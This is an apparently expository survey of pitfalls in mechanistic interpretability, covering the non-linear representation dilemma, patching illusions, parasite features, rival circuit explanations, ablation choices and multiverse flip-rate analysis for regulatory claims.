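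The proof builds the map one layer at a time. A single real number has unlimited digits, so it can hold a code that identifies the whole input. The map puts such a code in every number in the converted list. Suppose the code is 17 for the Mary sentence and 42 for the Anna sentence. In an ordinary run, every number in the list holds the code for the same sentence, and the map converts the list back to the original activation. The network gives its usual, correct answer.

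After a swap, the list contains 42 in the chosen position and 17 elsewhere. This combination never occurs in an ordinary run, so the map can convert it to any unused activation. The two codes identify both sentences, so they determine the algorithm's answer, "John". The map therefore converts the combination to an unused activation that makes the network output "John". There are always enough such activations, because the possible swaps are countable, while the activations that produce a given output form a continuous region, which contains uncountably many.

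This map is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network provides only a way to tell inputs apart and a way to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues call the map an extreme form of overfitting. Their theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

### Perfect scores on random networks

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks of various sizes as non-linear maps. They first studied a small network, with three layers of 16 neurons, that receives two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, an algorithm that compares each pair separately fitted the early layers well but the third layer much less well, which might have led a researcher to conclude that the comparisons happen early. With non-linear maps, the fit was nearly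 perfect in every layer. Even when the network had random weights, the most complex map scored over 80%.

The experiments on the indirect-object task used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A non-linear map at the middle layer aligned randomly initialised models of every size with the algorithm with 100% accuracy. The test considered only the two names in the sentence, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to networks that already solve the task, and these couldn't. The two smallest models still failed the task after full training, but the map could align them with the algorithm too, less accurately than before training.

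The test sentences were new, but their names could also appear in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested the map on names that weren't in the training sentences, it no longer worked on the random 410-million-parameter network. On the fully trained network, a non-linear map still scored 100% and a linear one did reasonably well. The map for the random network had probably learned something about particular names, much like the lookup table in the proof.

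Low scores can also mislead. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map for the smallest random model, the map's error hardly changed between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then suddenly dropped. Anyone who had stopped at step 5,000 would have reported that the network didn't match the algorithm. In the object-matching task, no map did better than about 50% for an algorithm that first copies one of the objects, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map exists. A map trained on only 1,000 examples could fit them with over 99% accuracy, but one trained on 1.28 million couldn't get above 55% even on its training data. The map was probably too small for the complicated function it had to learn.

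### Whether a simple map is better evidence

Sutter and colleagues also followed the 410-million-parameter Pythia model through training. It began to do the indirect-object task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. A four-layer map did nearly as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. One- and two-layer maps reached a perfect match only as training advanced. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

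The map needed for a perfect match therefore became simpler during training. This is reasonable evidence that training put the order of the names into a form that is easier to extract and change. It can support comparing two sets of weights when the map, data and task are the same, but not a general rule, such as that a match counts if the map has two layers or fewer, because nobody has a principled way to set the limit.

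Researchers had the same argument about probes. A powerful probe may learn the task by itself, while a weak one may miss information that the network uses. Some researchers proposed checking how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and others weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but they never agreed on a solution. Sutter and colleagues call the new version of this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Flexible maps can find variables that aren't in the network, while linear maps can miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly.

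Allowing only linear maps avoids the lookup table, but the result then can't count as independent support for the linear representation hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues have an intuition that the indirect-object results favour a linear reading, but say they can't justify it formally. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map may learn part of the task.

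A researcher should report the scores for maps of several sizes, on both the trained network and a random one. Only a gap between the two networks' scores at the smallest map sizes is evidence about the effect of training.

### The patching illusion

Swaps can mislead even when the map is only a rotation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches along a single direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1. The patch gives the base activation the source's value along that direction and leaves the rest alone:

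$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}} + (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}} - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}})\,\mathbf{v}$$

The patch can change the output only if the two activations differ along $\mathbf{v}$ and later layers respond to $\mathbf{v}$. Makelov and colleagues noticed that $\mathbf{v}$ can get these two properties from unrelated directions. One is a disconnected direction $\mathbf{d}$, along which the activations differ but which later layers ignore. The other is a dormant direction $\mathbf{m}$, which would affect the output but has the same value in both runs. If the two are perpendicular and $\mathbf{v}$ lies halfway between them, the patch works out as

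$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}} - \mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}})(\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{m})$$

The patch moves half of the difference along the ignored direction onto the dormant one, where it changes the output. The network behaves as if the patch had changed a variable it uses, but the patch created the path from the ignored direction to the output.

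Makelov and colleagues' toy network shows how convincing this can be. The network copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units have values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always 0, so only the third carries the signal. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
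|---|---|---|
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both patches produce exactly the source's output, so their accuracy is the same. After the second patch, however, the unit that really carries the signal still has its old value of 1.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Distributed alignment search picked out a direction inside a non-attention block that seemed to hold the order of the names, although Wang and colleagues had concluded that the block plays almost no role in the task. These blocks are especially vulnerable because, in GPT-2 small, they expand 768 numbers into 3,072 and then compress them back to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the expanded list have no effect on later layers. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most blocks between two components that pass a feature along.

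The same mechanism may explain why researchers can change a fact that a model recalls, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, by editing the weights of a layer that doesn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple edit of this kind, so the edit may also work by activating a dormant route.

They don't reject patching along directions altogether. In the activations that pass between layers, they found a direction for the order of the names and confirmed its role with further experiments on the circuit.

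#### The reply

Makelov and colleagues test for an illusion by removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore and patching along the rest. If the effect mostly disappears, they count the direction as illusory. Wu and colleagues argue that this test would also reject sound directions. In the toy network, the part of the third unit's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They get an output of 1.8 instead of 5 when they patch along it.

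That calculation uses the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than the length of 1 that the patch formula requires. When the direction is scaled to length 1, the output is 5, so the sound direction passes. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original test does scale the parts this way, but they say that this makes the problem they describe worse. However, the misleading direction from the table also gives 5 under the corrected test. The toy network therefore shows that the test can let an illusion through, which is the opposite of the weakness they describe.

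Wu and colleagues' general point about geometry is better. Activations vary in many ways that the next component ignores, and there is no reason to expect a direction the network uses to avoid all of that variation. Overlap with an ignored direction therefore doesn't by itself show that an explanation is wrong. Wu and colleagues would drop the word "illusion" and treat these cases as facts about how networks distribute information.

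They also question the evidence from GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues had relied on the change in the logit difference. For the directions inside non-attention blocks, their patches moved the scores towards the other name but rarely far enough to change the answer, so the interchange intervention accuracy was between 0.0% and 4.2%, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right. A researcher who required high accuracy would have rejected these directions.

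This is a good objection to the GPT-2 experiment, but it doesn't apply to the toy network, where a misleading direction gets a perfect score. The dispute is also partly about what the researcher claims, because patching along a direction can change the answer even if the network doesn't carry the order of the names along that direction.

### Parasite features

A misleading direction can also combine two directions that the network uses for different purposes. One separates the inputs by some property, and the other steers the output. The alignment map creates a connection between them that doesn't exist in the network. Sutter and colleagues call the combined direction a parasite feature.

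Two numbers are enough to show this. Suppose a layer's state is (gender, number), and only the sign of the second entry sets the verb, with negative for singular and positive for plural. "The woman" has the state (1, −0.5) and "the man" has the state (−1, −0.5). Take the woman as the source and the man as the base, and swap the component along the 45-degree direction $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The components are $0.5/\sqrt{2}$ for the source and $-1.5/\sqrt{2}$ for the base, so

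$$\mathbf{h}' = (-1, -0.5) + \frac{0.5-(-1.5)}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (-1,-0.5)+(1,1) = (0,\ 0.5)$$

The second entry is now positive, so the network continues "The man" with "are", even though gender never controlled the verb and both sentences had singular subjects. The reverse swap gives (0, −1.5), which leaves the verb singular. Both results fit the false rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs and masculine subjects take singular ones.

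Swapping the two entries separately reveals the problem. Swapping gender alone gives (1, −0.5), which is still singular, and swapping number alone changes nothing because both sentences have the same number. The rule also fails without any swap, because the network continues "The woman" with "is".

Makelov and colleagues' test might not detect this. It checks whether later layers ignore part of the direction, but a language model's later layers may well use gender, for instance to choose between "he" and "she". The steering direction isn't dormant either, because activations vary along it whenever the model processes a mixture of singular and plural subjects.

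#### When a linear map can find one

A rotation has to read and write along the same direction. A general linear map can read along one direction $\mathbf{r}$ and write along another, $\mathbf{w}$:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}} + \big(\mathbf{r}\cdot(\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}}-\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}})\big)\,\mathbf{w}$$

Sutter and colleagues let $\mathbf{r}$ be the direction that separates the inputs and include $\lambda$ times the steering direction in $\mathbf{w}$. If the two directions are perpendicular, every swap works as long as some $\lambda$ satisfies

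$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\max}+\delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}} < \lambda < \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}}$$

- $2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}$ is the minimum distance between the two classes of input along the reading direction, and $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference within a class.
- $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ is how far an activation must lie along the steering direction, on either side, to guarantee the corresponding output.
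- $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the furthest that any ordinary activation lies along the steering direction, and $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the closest that any of them comes to the threshold.

The lower limit makes $\lambda$ large enough for a swap between classes to push any activation past the threshold. The upper limit keeps $\lambda$ small enough that a swap within a class doesn't change the output. Both limits are easy to satisfy if the classes form tight, well-separated clusters. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations, but a rotation can't amplify the difference, so the classes have to be further apart.

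#### Gender and verb number

The first case study tested the false rule about gender on Pythia-1B. Every subject was singular, and the map had to make feminine subjects produce plural verbs. Sutter and colleagues used a map that applied a rotation and then linearly adjusted only two of the rotated numbers, one of which they swapped. They trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others. The swaps had strong effects in many layers, and the strongest were in layer 4. Plain rotations were less consistent.

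They repeated the test on two other models. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, a swap made the verb form predicted by the false rule about 17 times more likely relative to the other form, but only about 8 times when the map was a plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the effect was about 12 times with both kinds of map. Ordinary distributed alignment search can therefore find a strong effect for a rule that no competent model follows. A map for the real agreement between a subject's number and its verb had an effect of about 74 times.

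#### Carrying the one

Unlike the gender rule, which nobody would propose as an explanation, the variable in the second case study is one that researchers had seriously proposed. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might compute whether the last digits add up to more than 9 and, if they do, carry a 1 to the tens digit. If so, replacing this variable with its value from 18 + 11, where there is no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

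Llama gets over 99% of such sums right, but in an earlier benchmark, rotations couldn't align the model with the carry variable. Sutter and colleagues trained the slightly more flexible map on 34,400 pairs and tested it on 1,000. It could align the model with the variable, with its best results at layer 20. The map seems to be a better tool that found what rotations had missed.

They then kept the carry as the property to read, but required it to change the answer by some number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. No sensible method of addition does this, yet the map reached at least 96.6% accuracy for each of these numbers. High accuracy for a change of 10 is therefore very weak evidence that the model uses the carry in this way.

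Removing the two-dimensional subspace that the map identified lowered Llama's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Llama's accuracy barely depends on the subspace, though other components may have compensated for its loss. The arbitrary changes to the answer are more convincing evidence than the effect of removing the subspace. Neither result rules out a carry variable, because Llama could store one in a non-linear form.

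#### New words are not enough

In a third test, Llama read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and then named the sentiment. Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make the answer depend on the topic, positive for entertainment and negative for food. On test sentences whose nouns and adjectives were all new, swaps at layer 22 made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other answer.

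Testing on new words didn't expose this map, although testing on new names had exposed the one that fitted a random network. The earlier map was a lookup table that depended on memorised examples. This one uses directions for topic and sentiment that exist in the trained network and apply to new words.

#### Deciding what counts as a parasite

The definition requires the two directions to be causally independent in the network. Sutter and colleagues don't define independence formally, but they say it should usually hold if the properties are unrelated in the training data, like a subject's gender and a verb's number, or if moving along one direction doesn't affect how the network responds to the other. The carry is clearly related to the tens digit, so experiments have to determine whether their directions are independent.

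Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional plane that the map had found and recorded the output at each. In the gender and carry tasks, unedited inputs separated along one diagonal and the output changed along the other. Both classes of input lay in a region where the output stayed the same. For actual subject-verb number agreement, singular and plural inputs each lay in the region that produced the matching verb form. Plotting the outputs this way shows whether the direction that separates ordinary inputs is also the direction that changes the output.

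### Precautions

The table lists checks that these results support, along with errors that each could miss.

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Report the network's accuracy without swaps | A match with an algorithm for a task the network can't do | A false account of a task it can do, such as addition |
| Train the same map on a network with random weights | A map flexible enough to do the work itself | Parasites built from directions that training created |
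| Test on new names and words as well as new sentences | Lookup tables | Parasites, as in the sentiment test |
| Train the same map on a deliberately false rule | A map that can connect almost any property to any output | A false explanation that happens to score higher than the chosen rule |
| Compare the direction that separates ordinary inputs with the one that changes the output | Patching illusions and parasites | Properties that always occur together |
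| Remove the subspace during ordinary runs | A subspace the network doesn't need | A real role that other components take over |

Testing the false rule is probably the most useful addition to current practice, because the test uses the same network, data, map and amount of training as the original experiment. If the false rule scores as well as the real one, the score is not evidence for either rule.

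To separate anger from the risk of cancellation in the customer-email example, the researcher needs some pairs of emails that differ only in anger and others that differ only in the risk of cancellation. If swaps change the number of apologies only in the cancellation pairs, the label "anger" is wrong, regardless of the accuracy on the original emails. Even if the label is correct, a second circuit might produce the same behaviour.

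## Looking for rival explanations and varying the analyst's choices

Two different explanations can pass the same intervention tests. Suppose one researcher finds a circuit in the early layers of the customer-email model that produces its apologies, and another finds one in the late layers. Each circuit still produces the apologies when the researcher ablates everything else. One of the explanations may be wrong, in which case the researchers need an experiment that distinguishes between them. Or both may be right, because the model has two mechanisms and either is enough to produce the apologies. In that case, it would be a mistake to call either one the only circuit.

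If the evidence allows two conflicting explanations, neither is identifiable. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) count two explanations as conflicting only if they cover the same behaviour, simplify the network in the same way, and either propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. An account in terms of layers therefore doesn't conflict with one in terms of neurons. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of abstraction, so one circuit can have several interpretations.

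Learned tools are one source of rival explanations. An unrestricted alignment map can match a network to any algorithm for its task, and SAEs trained from different random weights learn some different features. But Méloux and colleagues found thousands of rival explanations without using any learned tool.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly.

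They then tried to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if a researcher treats everything above 0.5 as "on", and AND if the cutoff is 1.5. A reading of the whole circuit is valid if each neuron's gate is consistent with the gates that feed it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

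Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, from an algorithm to the network. XOR can be computed in more than one way, for example as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They took two algorithms for XOR and used the swapping test from causal abstraction to look for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and they found 159 different matches in total.

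The number of circuits somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because a circuit with a useless connection counts separately from the same circuit without it. The number of readings leaves some out, because the search ignored gates spread over several neurons. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that needing one more neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

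The median number of rival circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This makes sense because XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation of it has few chances to be wrong. A language model's behaviour is much richer, so these counts can't be extrapolated to language models. But even with more realistic data, a network that told handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

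### Redundancy and self-repair in language models

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, in the usual way of counting, so nobody can test every possible circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a circuit for the indirect-object task, then searched for a rival by penalizing reuse of the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit preferred the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, about twice as many as two random sets of the same sizes would. Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

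Researchers already knew about a different kind of redundancy, in which other components compensate after an important head or layer is removed. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the heads that took over from GPT-2's name movers had been mostly inactive until then. McGrath and colleagues described the same kind of self-repair in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are not such backups, because all of them are active whenever the network does the task.

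Their own results cast doubt on this. Removing either of the two circuits from the network cut accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's connections were still in place. An independent second mechanism should have kept performing the task, unless it relied on the few shared connections or the rest of the damaged network interfered with it. The experiment shows that many parts of GPT-2 can do the task alone, but not that GPT-2 normally uses many separate mechanisms.

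The smallest circuit they found has only three connections: from the input to the non-attention block in the first layer, from that block to one attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. By itself, this circuit chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three connections from the full network left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. A researcher who removed connections one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

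Such a small circuit plausibly works because John occurs twice in the sentence and Mary once. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the scores of names it attends to. In the three-connection circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it probably spreads its attention over the whole sentence, which would lower John's score more than Mary's. If this is right, the circuit solves the task without most of the steps in Wang and colleagues' account, and its success is weak evidence of how the full network solves it.

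Explanations that seem to compete can also apply to different inputs. When Chen and colleagues banned all three connections, they couldn't find a circuit that was right more than 80% of the time on the whole task, but they could when they searched separately for each order of the names. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also found that a circuit from one variant of a task can work badly on another. It proposes grouping examples by how the model processes them and finding a circuit for each group.

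### Which neurons in a group are necessary

In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published a demonstration on Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Asked a riddle about *The Lion King*, the model answered "Scar". When Goodfire removed 18 selected neurons, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers instead left the answer as "Scar". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) investigated how much of such a group is necessary, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all.

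The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the activations they had on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Across three models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, here "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, while random neurons never did. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that could change the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

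Simple addition may explain much of this apparent redundancy. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for "Scar" by 0.5 logits. If the preference starts at 1.8, any four neurons are enough to reverse it, so the group contains three separate sets that each work. If it starts at 4, nine neurons are necessary, and any two sets of nine must overlap. The neurons have the same effect in both cases, and only the starting preference differs.

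The data fit this account fairly well. The neurons' effects were nearly additive, and separate subsets worked in 13 of the 15 cases where the initial preference was below 4 logits, compared with 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the contrast needs confirmation. A researcher who reports that a second group of neurons also changes the answer should report the initial preference too.

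### How the type of ablation changes the result

In another of Yavuz's experiments, a model answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. Zeroing them removed a constant that later layers relied on, and there was no sign that the neurons held information about any particular capital.

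Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in any such experiment:

- the units, such as attention heads, neurons or SAE features
- whether to ablate a whole component or only some of its connections
- the replacement value, such as zero, an average, or the value from another input
- which tokens to change
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
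- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies, and no two had made the same set of six choices. Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect objects had originally kept 87% of the logit difference. Under other reasonable choices, it scored above 100% or below 0%, where a negative score means it gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Miller and colleagues consider ablating individual connections at the specified tokens to be closest to the original hypothesis, and the median in that version was well above 100%.

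A circuit's score also depends on whether the analyst averages before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit keeps 100% of the average difference. But it keeps 75% on the first sentence and 200% on the second, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they computed the percentages first. They also found that scores for single sentences varied enormously, so the circuit matched GPT-2 on average but not on many individual sentences.

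Some of these disagreements arise because researchers are asking different questions. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny network, compiled from a known program, that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only each character's position. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so by this test the connection isn't part of the circuit. It does count as part of the circuit if the researcher sets the activation to zero, because the network then loses the positions and fails. Both answers are correct, and the relevant one depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task.

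Explanations can also disagree because of chance differences in the data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly drew new datasets from the original examples and searched for a circuit in each. To measure the overlap between two circuits, they divided the number of shared connections by the number that appear in either circuit. The overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is above 0.8 over at least 100 such datasets. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also notes that swapping in equivalent examples can change a circuit substantially. More data should reduce this kind of disagreement, but it won't help researchers choose between explanations that fit all possible data equally well.

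Analysts' settings can affect the result more than the sample does. Méloux and colleagues varied how the search scored and combined connections on a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to name a year later than the one in the prompt. Two versions of the search produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections with an overlap of 0.09, although each circuit disagreed with the model on only about 20% of inputs. On a task that involved identifying indirect objects, the overlap was as low as 0.07, but those circuits were poor explanations because they disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs.

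A stricter standard of success can reduce the number of rivals. With one search method, when Chen and colleagues required a circuit to reproduce the network's probabilities for every possible next word, the two least similar circuits had an overlap of 0.34. When they required a circuit only to choose the right name, the lowest overlap was 0.06.

### Measuring how often the conclusion changes

A researcher who can't test every explanation can at least test every reasonable way of looking for one. Psychologists developed this approach, multiverse analysis, because analysts who are free to choose their methods can make almost any result look significant. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applies it to circuits. The procedure has five steps:

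1. List the choices that could affect the result, such as the search method, the type of ablation, the score and the size of the circuit. For each one, list the settings that a competent researcher could defend, with a published example.
2. Before seeing any results, write a fixed rule that turns a circuit into a conclusion. It should be a program, because a person or a language model might judge the same circuit differently on different days.
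3. Run every combination, and record those that fail or produce no circuit.
4. Count how many analyses reach each conclusion.
5. Repeat the count with each choice held fixed to find out which ones matter.

The flip rate is the probability that two analyses picked at random reach different conclusions:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of analyses and $n_c$ is the number that reach conclusion $c$. Suppose ten analyses of the customer-email model reach four conclusions about its apologies. Four analyses point to the early layers, three to the late layers and two to the middle layers, and one finds that no layers dominate. Then

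$$F = 1 - \frac{4\cdot 3 + 3\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 0}{10\cdot 9} = 1 - \frac{20}{90} \approx 0.78$$

If nine of the ten had agreed, the flip rate would have been 0.20.

### 15,840 analyses of one task

Mahale used GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. The grid varied the search objective, the type of ablation, the altered sentences that supplied replacement values, the score, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the sample of prompts. Mahale fixed the plan before the main run and took every setting from published software. Every run with one of the seven search objectives crashed, which left 15,840 analyses. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, and the remaining 7,561 produced a claim.

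Analyses that used comprehensiveness, one of the four scores, almost always produced a claim, while 78% of those that used sufficiency, another of the scores, produced none. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the claims, although only a quarter of the analyses used it.

Each claim stated whether early, middle or late layers dominated the circuit, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate was 73.2%. With nine possible claims, it could not have been much above 89%. The most common claim was that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit in the early layers (41.1% of the total), followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers (28.5%).

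These two claims contradict each other, but they mostly describe circuits of very different sizes. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same claim, which, given the totals, must have been the "early layers" one. These circuits account for 87% of that claim's support, and each includes at least 15% of all the connections in GPT-2 small. A third of all the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits that small chose the right name about 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Much of the 73.2% therefore reflects disagreement between circuits too large to explain much and circuits too small to do the task.

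Mahale's controls show how much disagreement remains when analysts standardise some of their choices.

| What all the analyses have in common | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Score | 59.4% |
| Claims that don't mention size | 57.3% |
| Claims that don't mention size, and circuits of equal size | 27.1% |

The last figure is the fairest summary of the disagreement about location, and it is still above the 20% threshold that Mahale set in advance. But it averages over very different cases. The largest circuits never conflicted with each other, while among smaller circuits of equal size, the flip rate for the full claims ranged from 34% to 58%.

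Mahale also ran the procedure on random circuits. At equal sizes, claims based on the real circuits had a flip rate of 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for the random ones. Across all sizes, claims based on random circuits were slightly more stable than those from the real searches, with a flip rate of 67.7%, but this comparison is misleading because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component and always leads to the same claim. The searches did find something about GPT-2, but they still led to conflicting claims about where the behaviour is located.

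The study covers only one model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m but had not done so when the paper appeared. The grid also treats all published settings as equally good ways to answer one question. Miller and colleagues showed that analysts who use different ablations can be asking different questions, so some of the analysts Mahale imagines would not be disagreeing.

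#### A criterion for regulatory filings

Mahale's main concern is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". If a company files an explanation based on a circuit, a second analyst with the same system and software should reach a compatible conclusion. Mahale proposes accepting a claim only if

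$$\pi^* \geq 1-\alpha$$

where $\pi^*$ is the share of analyses that reach the most common conclusion and $\alpha$ is the disagreement the regulator will tolerate. Even at a tolerance of 20%, a claim would need 80% support, and the most common claim about GPT-2 had 41.1%. The company would also have to publish its list of settings, its rule for turning circuits into claims, and the number of analyses that produced none.

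The criterion is practical because the regulator doesn't have to decide which setting is correct. But a company could pass by listing only settings that give the same result, or by filing a claim so vague that no analysis could contradict it, such as "attention heads contribute to the output". Somebody other than the company should choose the settings and how detailed the claim must be. Even when all the analyses in the grid agree, the claim may be false, because they may all rest on the same false assumption.

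### Whether different circuits are interchangeable

Different circuits might be harmless if they all do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. The model is given a sequence of unrelated words, followed by the start of the same sequence, and has to continue it. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using words that ranged from rare to very common. The average overlap between circuits for different word frequencies was as low as 0.37 in the largest model. A researcher might have concluded that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

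To check, Makou and colleagues started from the connections shared by all of a model's circuits and added those found only for one word frequency. The additions raised accuracy on words of other frequencies by 81–97% as much as on words of that frequency. In the four larger models, adding the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the shared connections alone and the full circuit.

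The copying result is much more convincing because they also showed that their method can detect a real difference. They trained small networks to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table, depending on a cue. Ablation confirmed that six of the networks used different components for these two rules. In those networks, connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other at all.

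Mahale replies that the circuits in the grid are not interchangeable. Two of them were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences, which is about what their accuracies would produce by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015).

This reply is weaker than it seems because, when two circuits are nearly always right, kappa depends on whether they make the same few mistakes. They could share a mechanism and still fail on different sentences because they lack different minor connections. Circuits that perform at chance, as the smallest ones in the grid did, have no mechanism worth comparing.

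Makou and colleagues' corresponding figure has the same weakness. Their circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in the four larger models. But they were right about 88–96% of the time, so they would have agreed on about 79–92% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. The better evidence is that the connections transferred to other words.

The two studies also varied different things. Makou and colleagues kept the search method and its settings fixed and changed the words, and nearly all their circuits did the task well. Mahale changed the method and the settings, and included circuits that couldn't do the task. Both could be right, because one method may return interchangeable circuits while different methods return circuits that lead to contradictory claims. To settle the dispute, someone would have to run Makou and colleagues' transfer test on accurate circuits of equal size from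 Mahale's grid.

Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the connections that most searches find. They also warn against the common shortcut of keeping all of a component's outgoing connections if the search selected any of them. In their models, this shortcut raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points, so an incomplete circuit could look nearly perfect.

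### When a rival matters

Whether a rival undermines an explanation depends on what the researcher claims.

| Claim about the customer-email model | What an equally good rival does to it |
|---|---|
| This circuit can produce apologies when everything else is ablated. | Nothing. Several circuits may be able to. |
| Editing these activations reduces apologies on emails like these. | Nothing. This is a measured effect. |
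| Apologies come from the early layers. | Undermines it, if the rival is in the late layers. |
| Without this circuit, the model can't apologise. | Undermines it, unless the researcher has removed the circuit and looked for compensation. |
| Two versions of the model apologise for different reasons, because their circuits differ. | Undermines it, if repeated searches on one version differ as much. |

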